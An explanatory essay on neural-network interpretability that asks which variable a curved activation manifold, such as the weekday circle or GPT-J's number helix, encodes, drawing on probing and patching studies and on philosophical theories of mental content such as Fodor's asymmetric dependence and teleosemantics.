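# Which variable does a curved manifold of neural network activations encode?

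## What does it mean to say that a curve of activations encodes a variable?

A neural network turns its input into an output by computing intermediate lists of numbers, called activations. When researchers vary one quantity in the input, such as the day of the week or the size of a number, and record the activations each time, they often lie along a curve or surface, called an activation manifold. Researchers commonly say that the manifold encodes a variable, such as the weekday, the magnitude of a number, or its last digit. Such a claim is a content ascription. One manifold usually fits several content ascriptions, and it is not obvious what would make one of them correct.

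### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from language models built as transformers, the dominant design. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are units such as a word, a piece of a word or a short number. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that several studies below examine). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

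Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that at any token position:

vector after layer *n* = vector after layer *n* − 1 + attention update + MLP update

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, unrolls this formula to show that the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus every update so far. This running sum is the residual stream, a picture that later work takes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that "hidden state", "activation vector" and "residual stream" are all names for the same vector.

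A vector of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the activation space. If we run the model on one input and read the vector at one position after one layer, we get one point in this space.

### From points to a curve

Suppose a researcher feeds a model 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each time records the vector at the number's position after the same layer. Each number gives one point, and if neighbouring numbers have nearby vectors, the points lie along a curve that may bend, coil or close on itself. The procedure doesn't guarantee this, but it happens often. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) varied one concept at a time inside template sentences and found curved sets of activations in several domains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), the average vectors for each character count in a line of text trace a curve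 that needs six dimensions. The most studied case is the number helix, which *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) fitted to the vectors for integers.

The days of the week are a simpler example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days form clusters around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The circle occupies only two of the many dimensions, so one can see it by projecting the activations onto a suitable plane.

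The data consist of points, and the researcher supplies the curve. Fitting a curve means finding a compact description of where the points lie. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) reduce the vectors to the 64 directions along which they vary most, average the vectors that belong to each day, and run a smooth curve (a cubic spline) through the seven averages. Every position on the curve then has a coordinate, like a distance along a road. The other common method is to choose a formula in advance, such as a straight line plus some circles, and use regression to find the coefficients that bring it closest to the data.

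The averages for each value can lie close to a line even if the individual activations do not (*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, 2026). In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) collected excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, and found that the scatter within a single day was 0.65 of the circle's radius. Much of it came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. After they subtracted that common shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius and seven separate clusters appeared.

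The second caution is that the stretches of the curve between the points may not correspond to anything in the model, and for weekdays they appear not to. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the arc from Monday to Tuesday represents the hours of Monday, since the phrases "very early" and "very late" pulled a day's activation towards the previous or the next day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect with clock times, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation due to clock time (99.8 percent) lay outside the plane of the circle, and pushing activations along the arcs barely changed the hour the model predicted. The spline passes smoothly through these regions by construction, whether or not anything in the model corresponds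 to them.

### A curve does not come with labels

A variable here is a function from inputs to values. Engels and colleagues define "feature" in nearly the same way, and give as an example the function that takes each integer token to the integer it names. A single input has a value on many variables. The token "7" has the value 7 on *magnitude* and the value *odd* on *parity*. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a distance to the definition. It defines a feature as a set of values together with a distance between them, so that it matters how far apart two values are as well as whether they differ.

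A researcher who draws the weekday circle chooses to colour each point by the day in the prompt. As long as the seven days occupy seven distinct places, any variable that assigns one value to each day could label those places instead. One such variable is the number of letters in the day's English name, which is 6 for Monday, 7 for Tuesday and 9 for Wednesday. More generally, if *h* maps inputs to points and never sends two inputs to the same point, then for every variable *V* on those inputs there is a rule *g*, possibly a complicated one, with *V*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)). So "the curve encodes *V*" must mean more than that the values of *V* can label its points, or every such curve would encode every variable on its inputs.

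Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the item inside the system that does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. An essay on the LessWrong forum, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, recommends this distinction to researchers who study neural networks because they use the word "feature" for both. They sometimes mean a direction in activation space and sometimes a dog's ear in a photograph. For the weekdays, the vehicle is the circle, or the plane that contains it. Describing the circle's shape, however exactly, describes only the vehicle, and saying what it represents is a further claim.

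A third item is the readout, the later layers that use the vector to compute something, such as which day comes three days later. Philosophers call the readout the consumer. It matters because a network can contain information that its later layers never use.

### Probes and patching

Besides fitting curves, researchers rely on two operations. One is training a probe, a small classifier or regression, to recover a variable from activations. They collect activations, label each with the variable's correct value, fit the probe on some of these pairs and test it on the rest. Engels and colleagues used a circular probe, which linearly maps the five directions of greatest variation to two numbers. For day number *d*, these should be cos(2π*d*/7) and sin(2π*d*/7), the coordinates of a point on a circle.

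The researcher chooses the target values and could have chosen others. Seven points in general position span six dimensions, so a linear probe can fit any assignment of numbers to the seven days, including the letter counts. Recovering a variable therefore shows rather little by itself. Barez and colleagues add that a probe may succeed by detecting another property that happens to correlate with the target, and that the readout may not use the property at all.

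Patching addresses that last worry. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and stores an activation, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the activation at the same place with the stored one. If the output changes accordingly, the readout depends on what was replaced. Researchers can also patch only part of a vector or insert an artificial value, and Engels and colleagues did both. They took prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and edited the vector at the day's position in the prompt. They set its circular part to the point for a different day and replaced the rest with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the one implied by the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire vector did. These models therefore use the circle, or at least the plane it lies in, to compute the answer.

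Intervening on the activation does not give the curve a unique label. Moving the activation from Monday's place to Wednesday's changes the day name, but it also changes the number of days since Monday from 0 to 2 and the number of letters in the name from 6 to 9. The intervention shows that the activation's position on the curve affects the readout, but not which of these variables the position encodes.

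Neuroscientists face the same problem, as Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) show in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*. Suppose one can infer from a brain response whether an apple is ripe. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, the response may represent colour instead. One of their measures, sensitivity, divides the information that the response carries about a variable by the total uncertainty about that variable, and reaches 1 when one can infer the variable without error. In this experiment, ripeness and colour get the same score. Their remedy is to find apples that are both ripe and green. Weekdays offer no equivalent case, because no day is called Monday and also falls three days after Monday.

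### When are two labels rivals?

Consider three labels for the seven points:

- the day's name;
- the number of days since Monday, from 0 to 6;
- the position in a seven-step cycle.

Over the seven days, these variables are coextensive, meaning that the value of any one fixes the values of the others. If that were all that mattered, the three claims about what the curve encodes would be the same claim in different words, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

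They conflict once each includes an account of what the readout can do with the values. For example, the network might be asked which day comes four days after Saturday. If the values are only names, they can only be the same or different, and the readout needs something like a table with an entry for each pair of day and interval. If the values are counts from Monday, the readout can add 5 + 4 to get 9, but no day is numbered 9, so a further step must turn it into Wednesday. If the values are positions on a seven-step cycle, 9 and 2 are the same value, so 5 + 4 is already 2, which is Wednesday. The second and third readings therefore disagree about a fact inside the network, namely whether it ever distinguishes a sum of 9 from a sum of 2.

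Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this kind of difference in Llama-3.1-8B, most cleanly with months. To find the month six months after August, the model could step around a circle of twelve months, or it could compute 6 + 8 = 14 and convert 14 into February. They took part of the activation at the last position of the question, after layer 18, and patched it into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60 percent of cases the model printed the ordinary sum (14 in this example) or the sum plus 100, and it never printed a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but patching them produced different numbers. So at that place in the network, the activation carries a plain sum rather than a position in a twelve-step cycle.

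Feucht and colleagues still found the circular arrangement at the position of the input day or month throughout the layers. At the last position, where the addition happens, they could not reliably find it for the answer until layers 22 to 25. Anyone who says what a curve encodes therefore has to specify which activations they mean, including the layer and token position, since the best description may change from one to the next. Engels and colleagues concluded from their patching experiments that the circles are the basic unit of the computation. The later result suggests that, at least in this model, the circle supplies an input to a calculation that works on different principles.

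Even the choice of which day counts as 0 can be more than a matter of wording. If a code for days is used only to answer questions about days, it makes no difference whether Monday is 0 or 5, provided that the readout makes the matching correction. But Llama-3.1-8B appears to use the same machinery to add days and to add ordinary numbers, so patching between the two tasks can reveal which number goes with which day. Patching between weekday and addition prompts fitted Monday = 5, whereas another kind of intervention worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. Neither result matches the label "days since Monday", which implies Monday = 0, so that label may well be false of this network. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how the model numbers the days.

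On this account, two claims about what a curve encodes are rivals if they differ over some input, over an operation the readout performs, or over how the curve connects with other tasks. If they differ in none of these ways, they are probably the same claim. Numbers allow many more possible labels than weekdays do, and the labels overlap in more complicated ways. In both cases, the question is what evidence shows that one claim is right and its rivals are wrong.

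## Which variables could the number helix encode?

A whole number has a size, digits, and a remainder when divided by any given number, and any of these could label its place on a curve. The number helix describes where a model's vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 lie. It has one straight part and several circular parts, and each suggests a different variable that the helix could encode.

### Fitting the helix

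Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly with GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters that represents each integer from 0 to 360 as a single token. They recorded the residual stream after the model's first layer for 360 integers and looked for patterns in how the vectors change as the integer increases.

A Fourier transform splits a sequence into components that each repeat at a different interval, called the period. In GPT-J's number vectors, the components with periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. The vectors also follow a nearly linear trend from 0 to 99 along their first principal component, which is the direction in which they vary most. Their position along it jumps at 100, so the model seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different region of the space, and Kantamneni and Tegmark limited the fit to numbers below 100.

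To capture both regularities, they proposed this formula for the vector of a number *a*:

*h*(*a*) = *C* · *B*(*a*)

Here *B*(*a*) is a list of nine numbers: *a* itself, then cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each of the nine columns of the matrix *C* is a direction in activation space. The vector for *a* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the matching entry of *B*(*a*). With a single period, the points would lie on an ordinary helix. The version with four periods is a "generalized helix", in which four circles share one straight direction.

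To estimate *C* by linear regression, they took the vectors at the position of the first number in addition prompts, reduced them to 100 dimensions, found the coefficients that best reproduce the reduced vectors from *B*(*a*), and converted those coefficients back to the full space. They chose the four periods themselves.

The Fourier peaks support the periods 2, 5 and 10, but the support for 100 is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that they are cautious about slow components. They included the component with period 100 partly because it was large and partly because they assumed that a base-10 number system makes 100 a natural period. Their caution is justified, because a trend and a slow cycle have similar Fourier transforms. For example, a straight line over the numbers 0 to 99 contains no circle, yet 61 percent of its variance falls in the component with period 100.

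The peak at period 2 is fragile for a different reason. It appears with 360 numbers but not with 361, probably because the transform of an odd number of points has no frequency of exactly one cycle every two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept this period because patching suggested that it matters for addition.

A robust peak at period 10 does not guarantee that a linear probe can recover a number's units digit. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in simple counts of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained several networks on the same text, including a transformer and an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time. The LSTM's number vectors had more power at period 10 than the transformer's, but a linear probe recovered the units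 digit from the LSTM's vectors no better than chance.

A construction from their proof shows how this can happen. It places a number with *m* complete tens and units digit *r* on a line at position *Ar* + *Bm*. If *B* is small, numbers with the same units digit sit close together. As *B* grows, these groups spread out and interleave until a linear probe does little better than chance, but the peak at period 10 stays the same height because it depends only on *A*. Fu and colleagues also prove that without any power at period 10 or its harmonics, no linear probe can do better than chance. So a peak at period 10 shows that the average vector differs between units digits, which is necessary for linear decoding but does not guarantee it.

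### Six readings

Researchers have proposed at least six variables for vectors of this kind.

- Linear magnitude: Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, conclude that models store a number's value along a straight direction.
- Logarithmic magnitude: AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, and Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, argue for a compressed scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 20 to 40.
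- Decimal digits: Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, hold that models give each digit a circle of its own.
- Parity and other residues: the residue mod *T* is the remainder when one divides a number by *T*, and Fu and colleagues treat linearly decodable residues mod 2, 5 and 10 as the sign that a model has learned more than a spectrum.
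- The digit string: Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, find that models partly treat a number as a piece of text, so that 100 and 200 are close because they differ in one character.
- The number itself: Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, and Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, decode the exact integer and take the waves to be a precise code for it.

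Other variables are possible. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes a manifold organised by carries in models that read one digit at a time, along with a continuous "carry potential" that the model has to convert into a whole digit. The digits 0 and 9 are far apart on that manifold, whereas they would be neighbours on a clock face.

Some of these proposals are more similar than their names suggest. Zhu and colleagues worked with numbers of two to ten digits and trained their probes to predict log₂(*x*) instead of *x* to keep the regression stable. A straight direction that tracks log₂(*x*) is a logarithmic scale, so despite the paper's title, the probes fit a logarithmic reading at least as well as a linear one. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also used log₂ as the target. Its linear probes explained over 99.8 percent of the variance in Mistral-7B on synthetic data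 that mixed decimals with scientific notation, but only 51 percent on numbers in real scientific papers. AlQuabeh and colleagues add that a logarithm looks straight over a short range, so a study of a narrow range could report a linear scale where a wider one would show compression.

The researchers also used different data. The helix describes GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 99 after early layers. Kadlčík and colleagues examined input embeddings for 0 to 999, and Marjieh and colleagues began with similarity ratings that models gave when prompted. Cacioli suggests that the conflicting reports may come from applying different methods to the same underlying representation. That may be true of some of them, but it leaves open which variable the representation encodes.

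### The position of 37

Working out *B*(37) shows how the readings overlap. On the circle of period *T*, the angle of a number *a* is 360° × *a*/*T*, minus any whole turns. For *a* = 37 and *T* = 10, the formula gives 1332°, which is three whole turns plus 252°, so the angle is 252°.

| Part of the helix | Angle of 37 | Coordinates of 37 | Numbers below 100 in the same place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 37 | only 37 |
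| Period 100 | 133.2° | (−0.68, 0.73) | only 37 |
| Period 10 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) | 7, 17, 27 and so on |
| Period 5 | 144° | (−0.81, 0.59) | 2, 7, 12 and so on |
| Period 2 | 180° | (−1, 0) | all odd numbers |

Each row suggests a different variable: magnitude for the linear coordinate, the units digit for the circle of period 10, the residue mod 5 for the circle of period 5, and parity for the last row. The activation is a single vector, the sum of all these contributions, and the formula gives no reason to treat one row as the content and the others as by-products.

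The "circle" in the last row is just two points on a line. Its coordinates are cos(π*a*) and sin(π*a*), and for every whole number *a*, sin(π*a*) is 0, while cos(π*a*) is 1 if *a* is even and −1 if *a* is odd. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that the column of *C* for this sine has negligible magnitude. This follows from the algebra rather than from anything about GPT-J, because the sine is zero on all the data and so gives the regression nothing to fit.

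The circle of period 100 is ambiguous for a different reason. The numbers from 0 to 99 go round it exactly once, and each equals its own residue mod 100. Position in a cycle of 100 steps and magnitude along a curved line therefore assign the same value to every point. The two variables differ at 137, where the position is 37 and the magnitude is 137. This case is hard to use for telling them apart, however, because GPT-J's vectors jump at 100.

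In one test of this circle within the range, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix of period 100 to all numbers that do not end in 3, then projected the remaining numbers onto it. The omitted numbers landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. This is evidence that the points follow a continuous curve, but either a bent number line or a cycle of 100 steps would produce this result.

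The linear part and the circle of period 100 are also hard to separate. Over 0 to 99, *a* and sin(2π*a*/100) have a correlation of −0.78, so a regression can partly substitute one for the other. In the fitted matrix, most of the directions are nearly at right angles, but those for the linear part and this sine overlap noticeably. Calling the first "magnitude" and the second "cycle" therefore suggests a clearer separation than the data support.

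The digit reading places the points slightly differently from the helix. If the tens digit has its own circle, as Levy and Geva propose, then all the numbers from 30 to 39 should share one place on it, at 108°. On the helix's circle of period 100, the same numbers spread from 108° to 140.4°. A probe trained to predict the ten digit positions can still do well on the helix, because 37, for example, lies nearer to 108° than most other numbers do. We therefore can't tell from a successful digit probe which arrangement the model has.

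### The units digit and a pair of residues

For the units digit there is an even closer rival. Each digit corresponds to exactly one pair of residues, mod 2 and mod 5:

| Units digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residue mod 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Residue mod 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Only the digit 7 corresponds to the pair (1, 2). For any pair (*p*, *q*), the corresponding digit is the last digit of 5*p* + 6*q*. For (1, 2), the sum is 5 + 12 = 17, which gives 7. The units digit and the pair are therefore coextensive over all whole numbers, not only those below 100. No input can separate these two variables in the way that a ripe green apple would separate ripeness from colour.

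The correspondence also holds under addition. For example, 7 + 8 = 15, which ends in 5. Adding the pairs for 7 and 8 gives (1, 2) + (0, 3) = (1, 5), and since 5 counts as 0 mod 5, the result is (1, 0), the pair for 5. A network could therefore add units digits in either format and get the same answer. Mathematicians write the correspondence as Z/10 ≅ Z/2 × Z/5, and Fu and colleagues use it in explaining why training on decimal addition produces the periods 2, 5 and 10 together.

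The helix could encode a number's last digit or its residues modulo 5 and 2. Its circle of period 10 has a separate place for each digit, and so does the combination of the circle of period 5 with the parity coordinate. One could read the three components as a digit plus two residues, as two residues plus a redundant circle of period 10, or as a single digit code whose harmonics happen to have periods 5 and 2.

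By the test for rival labels that we used for weekdays, the two claims differ only if they imply different readouts, and they might do so for carrying. Adding 37 and 48 requires checking whether 7 + 8 reaches 10. If the digits lie on an ordered scale, the readout can compare their sum with a threshold. The pairs (1, 2) and (0, 3), which are the remainders of 7 and 8 after division by 2 and 5, contain the same information but don't preserve the order of the digits, so a readout that used them would need a more complicated rule.

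### Why decoding cannot choose

A decoder is any rule that takes an activation and returns a value, such as a trained probe. As with the weekdays, if every number has its own vector, there is a decoder for any variable that depends only on the number, even how many letters its English name has.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made this point about probes for grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They measured what a representation reveals about a property by the mutual information between the two, which is how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the property. They assumed that a language model never maps two different inputs to the same vector, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about any grammatical property as the original sentence.

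The same argument applies to numbers. If the numbers 0 to 99 are equally likely, the vector provides 1 bit about parity, 3.3 bits about the units digit and 6.6 bits about the number itself, the maximum possible for each variable. The token "37" provides just as much before the network has computed anything. All three variables would also get the top score of 1 on Pohl and colleagues' sensitivity measure.

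Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers need a rigorous account of how easily a property can be extracted. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied that mutual information was the wrong goal. Encrypting a document preserves its mutual information with its topic but makes the document useless to a reader without the key. They therefore measure the information that a limited family of decoders can extract. They see the choice of family as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property. If the family includes every possible function, the encrypted and plain versions are equally useful again.

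The most common choice is linear decoders, which take a weighted sum of the activation's entries and add a constant. On an exact helix, such a sum can only produce combinations of nine functions of *a*:

- a constant;
- *a* itself;
- the parity coordinate cos(π*a*);
- the cosines and sines of periods 5, 10 and 100.

The constant replaces the period-2 sine, which is zero at every integer. A function on the integers 0 to 99 can take any value at each of the 100 integers, so these functions form a 100-dimensional space. Linear decoders can compute only the functions in a 9-dimensional subspace of it.

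This family excludes most variables. If someone assigned values to the hundred numbers at random, the best linear decoder would account for only about 8 percent of the variance in those values on average. The family also excludes a number's residue mod 3, whether it is prime, and how many letters are in its English name.

The restriction mostly rules out variables that nobody had proposed. Magnitude and parity are in the family exactly, while a linear decoder can only approximate the logarithm. If the units digit is treated as a quantity that climbs from 0 to 9 and then drops back, the best linear decoder accounts for 84 percent of its variance. But a probe for digits is usually a classifier, which computes a score for each possible answer and picks the highest. Suppose the score for the digit *d* is cos(2π(*a* − *d*)/10), which is a weighted sum of the two coordinates of period 10. This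 score is highest when *d* is the units digit of *a*, so a linear classifier can read the units digit off the helix without error. The same construction recovers the residue mod 5 from the circle of period 5 and the exact number from the circle of period 100, and the linear coordinate is enough for the tens digit.

The restriction is even weaker for real activations, because they do not form an exact helix. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can fit any function to the hundred numbers in its training set, as it could for the seven weekdays. Cacioli had this problem with 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions. The linear probes fitted the logarithm perfectly at every layer, so Cacioli could not use the quality of the fit to choose which layer to study. Testing probes on numbers left out of training removes this problem, but it does not rule out the variables that an exact helix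 already allows.

We also cannot rank the remaining variables by how well a linear probe recovers them. In the transformer that Fu and colleagues trained, a linear probe scored 85.4 for the residue mod 10 but only 63.5 for the residue mod 5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The units digit determines the residue mod 5, so using the first probe to find the digit and then looking up its remainder would score at least 83. The direct probe probably scores lower because of the geometry. The digits 2 and 7 have the same residue mod 5 but lie opposite each other on the circle of period 10, so a linear probe has to rely on the component of period 5, which may be weaker or noisier. The scores therefore reflect how the points are arranged as well as what information they contain. In large pretrained models, the probes for the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 are all nearly perfect, so their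 scores don't provide a ranking anyway.

The choice of decoder also explains a disagreement about whether models encode a number's exact value. At every layer, the linear probes of Zhu and colleagues came within 1 percent of the correct value less than half the time. Levy and Geva trained circular probes on 1,800 numbers in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and tested them on 200 others. Probes with one circle per decimal digit got every digit right in 91 percent of cases in one model and 92 percent in the other. When they used a single circle with 2,000 positions instead, the probes identified the number less than 1 percent of the time. Levy and Geva inferred that models represent a number's digits and not its value, although they allowed that other, redundant representations might also exist.

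Kadlčík and colleagues then recovered the exact value. Their probe compares a vector with combinations of waves of many periods, one combination for each integer from 0 to 999, and returns the integer that matches best. It was nearly perfect in almost all the models they tried, on numbers left out of its training. It scored zero when they shuffled the vectors or replaced them with random ones, so the result does not come from the probe's flexibility alone. Štefánik and colleagues extended it to numbers in ordinary sentences, on topics such as cooking and medicine, and to most of the layers inside the models. The earlier failures therefore came from the decoders. One large circle does badly because neighbouring numbers on a circle of 2,000 places are 0.18° apart, so a little noise is enough to confuse them, whereas neighbouring digits on a circle of ten are 36° apart.

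The one clear exception was OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its number embeddings showed little of the wave pattern and the probe did poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong. It presumably encodes the values in a form this probe does not fit, so failing to decode a variable is not good evidence that the variable is absent.

The success of the wave probe does not favor the last of the six readings, on which the vectors encode the number itself. The probe only picks one of a thousand rows in a table, and the researchers supplied the name of each row. If they had named the rows by their digits, calling row 37 "three tens and seven units", the probe would have picked the same rows with the same accuracy, and the result would have looked like evidence for digits.

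## How does this relate to the disjunction problem in theories of content?

Philosophers have faced a version of this problem since the 1970s, when several of them began trying to explain in purely physical terms how a brain state can be about something outside the brain. Resemblance does not explain it, because a photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other. The photograph is of Judy and not her twin Trudy because Judy played the right causal part in producing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* takes this example from a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. That paper led to a family of theories that start from the idea that a brain state means *cow* because cows cause it.

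### Cows and horses on dark nights

Suppose a state occurs in a farmer's brain whenever she sees a cow, and one dark night a horse sets it off. Intuitively, she has mistaken the horse for a cow. But if the state means whatever causes it, it means "cow or horse on a dark night", since both cause it. The animal in the field is a horse on a dark night, so the state is correct. The same reasoning applies to any other mistake, so the farmer can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem in the 1980s, after the logical term for a statement of the form "A or B".

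Some symbols mean "A or B" and are correct whichever of the two causes them, while others mean only A and are incorrect when B causes them. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* quotes a 1987 passage in which Fodor says that a workable causal theory has to allow for both cases. This is difficult because both kinds of symbol can have the same causes.

Unwanted causes don't have to involve a mistake. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" makes people think of dogs. Nobody who does so has a false belief, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out, but the thought still doesn't mean "dog or question about Fido". Similarly, if a language model's prompt mentions "one more than 36", a vector near the usual place of 37 might appear although the text contains no "37".

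Fred Dretske tried to solve the problem in 1981 by distinguishing the period in which an animal learns to use a state from the period afterward. On his account, a state carries the information that a cow is present only if the probability of a cow, given the state, is 1. This condition leaves no room for error, so he applied it only to the learning period. After that, a horse can trigger the state, which then misrepresents the horse as a cow.

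Fodor objected first that no clear line separates learning from having learned, and second that a horse on a dark night would also have set off the state during the learning period if one had come by. The lessons therefore fit "cow or horse on a dark night" as well as they fit "cow". If we reply that the teacher meant the pupil to learn *cow*, we are explaining one person's thoughts by another's. For neural networks the first objection is much weaker, since training usually stops at a known step. The second applies in full, because any network will meet inputs that its training left out.

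### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and revised in 1990, compares the causes with one another. Suppose we could break the link between cows and the farmer's state, so that cows no longer set it off. Horses would then stop setting it off too, because they do so only when she takes them for cows. Now suppose we break the link with horses instead, perhaps by giving her a torch. Cows would go on setting off the state as before. The horse link depends on the cow link, and the cow link does not depend on the horse link. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and proposed that a state means the cause on which all its other causes depend. In full, the state means *cow* if:

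1. it is a law that cows cause the state;
2. whenever anything else causes it, that link depends on the cow link, and the cow link does not depend on it in return;
3. the dependence holds at a single time, and is more than a record of how the links arose.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean food. The bell's effect depends historically on the food's effect, but breaking the link between food and salivation now would not instantly break the link between the bell and salivation.

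The proposal also rules out the disjunction as the state's content. The generalisation "cows or dark-night horses cause the state" is true only because cows cause the state, so it isn't the basic one.

The main objection is that Fodor has not explained why the dependence should hold. The state is a pattern of nerve cells firing, and many things could produce such a pattern without cows being involved, so it is unclear why horses could produce it only because cows can. The natural explanation, that the state means *cow* and the farmer mistakes the horse for one, is circular because the dependence was supposed to explain the state's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to several critics and offers no reply that avoids it.

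Adams and Aizawa also raise a more specific problem. An electrode in the right place could set off the state even if cows no longer did, and condition 2 would then fail. Researchers already do the same thing to neural networks by patching. They can write the vector for 37 into the residual stream when the prompt contains no number, and could still do so if the token "37" stopped producing that vector. Since researchers can patch any activation, no activation would meet condition 2 as it stands. A defender of the theory could exclude outside interventions, but would need a reason that does not rely on what the vector means.

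### What does the frog's eye tell it?

Teleological theories, also called teleosemantics, rely instead on function. The height of a column of mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, and we could use the same tube to measure either. In a thermometer, the height represents temperature because the thermometer's function is to measure temperature. Teleological theories apply this idea to brains. They usually take a part's function to be the effect for which natural selection favoured parts of that kind.

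The standard test case is a frog that shoots out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its pond, such things are mostly flies, which are food. The state in the frog's visual system that triggers the tongue could therefore mean *fly*, *food* or *small, dark, moving thing*. Which of these it means determines when the state is wrong. If the frog snaps at an inedible pellet flicked past it, the state is wrong on the first two readings and correct on the third.

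Fodor argued in 1990 that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog's detector represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If the two always went together where frogs evolved, snapping at either was equally useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the usual reply that selection depends on causes, not merely on what goes together. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping kept animals alive, so only pumping is the heart's function. That reply is sound, but it does not settle the frog's case, because the detector fed frogs by responding to small, dark, moving things, so both properties helped to keep it in existence.

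Ruth Millikan holds that a state's content depends on its consumer, the system that uses the state. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains her distinction between producers and consumers with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkey that calls is the producer, the monkeys that respond are the consumers, and the meaning of the call depends on the circumstances to which their response is suited. In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. Its past successes depended on food being where the frog snapped, so Millikan holds that the state means *frog food*.

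Critics reply that the frog's success also depends on other conditions, such as the fly carrying no infection and no crow standing nearby, and it seems absurd to include these in what the frog's visual state represents. Paul Pietroski made a related objection with a story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a state that red things trigger, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf nearby, even though a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, arguing that what a state represents can differ from the properties that cause it, since otherwise no animal could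 represent something as nutritious.

Karen Neander instead bases the state's content on what the detector responds to. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog ever had, and the frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutritional value. It responds to size, darkness and movement, so on her view the state means something small, dark and moving. Frogs can still be wrong on this view. A frog with damage to its thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs, which are neither small nor fly-like. Neander also argues that her reading fits the science of vision, which explains how animals get from visible features to hidden ones. However, her theory covers only sensory and perceptual states. It does not extend to a thought about tomorrow, for example, because tomorrow cannot have caused that thought.

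The two approaches also differ on the number helix, if training can stand in for natural selection. GPT-J's earliest layers respond to which token is present and have access to quantities only through tokens. If we extend Neander's rule beyond perception, the vector therefore means something like *the token "37"*. Under Millikan's rule, the content depends on the later layers that add. They give the right sum when the vector's position matches the number the token names, so the content is that number, or whichever aspect of it the addition requires. This is closer to what interpretability researchers usually want to know, because they are trying to explain the arithmetic.

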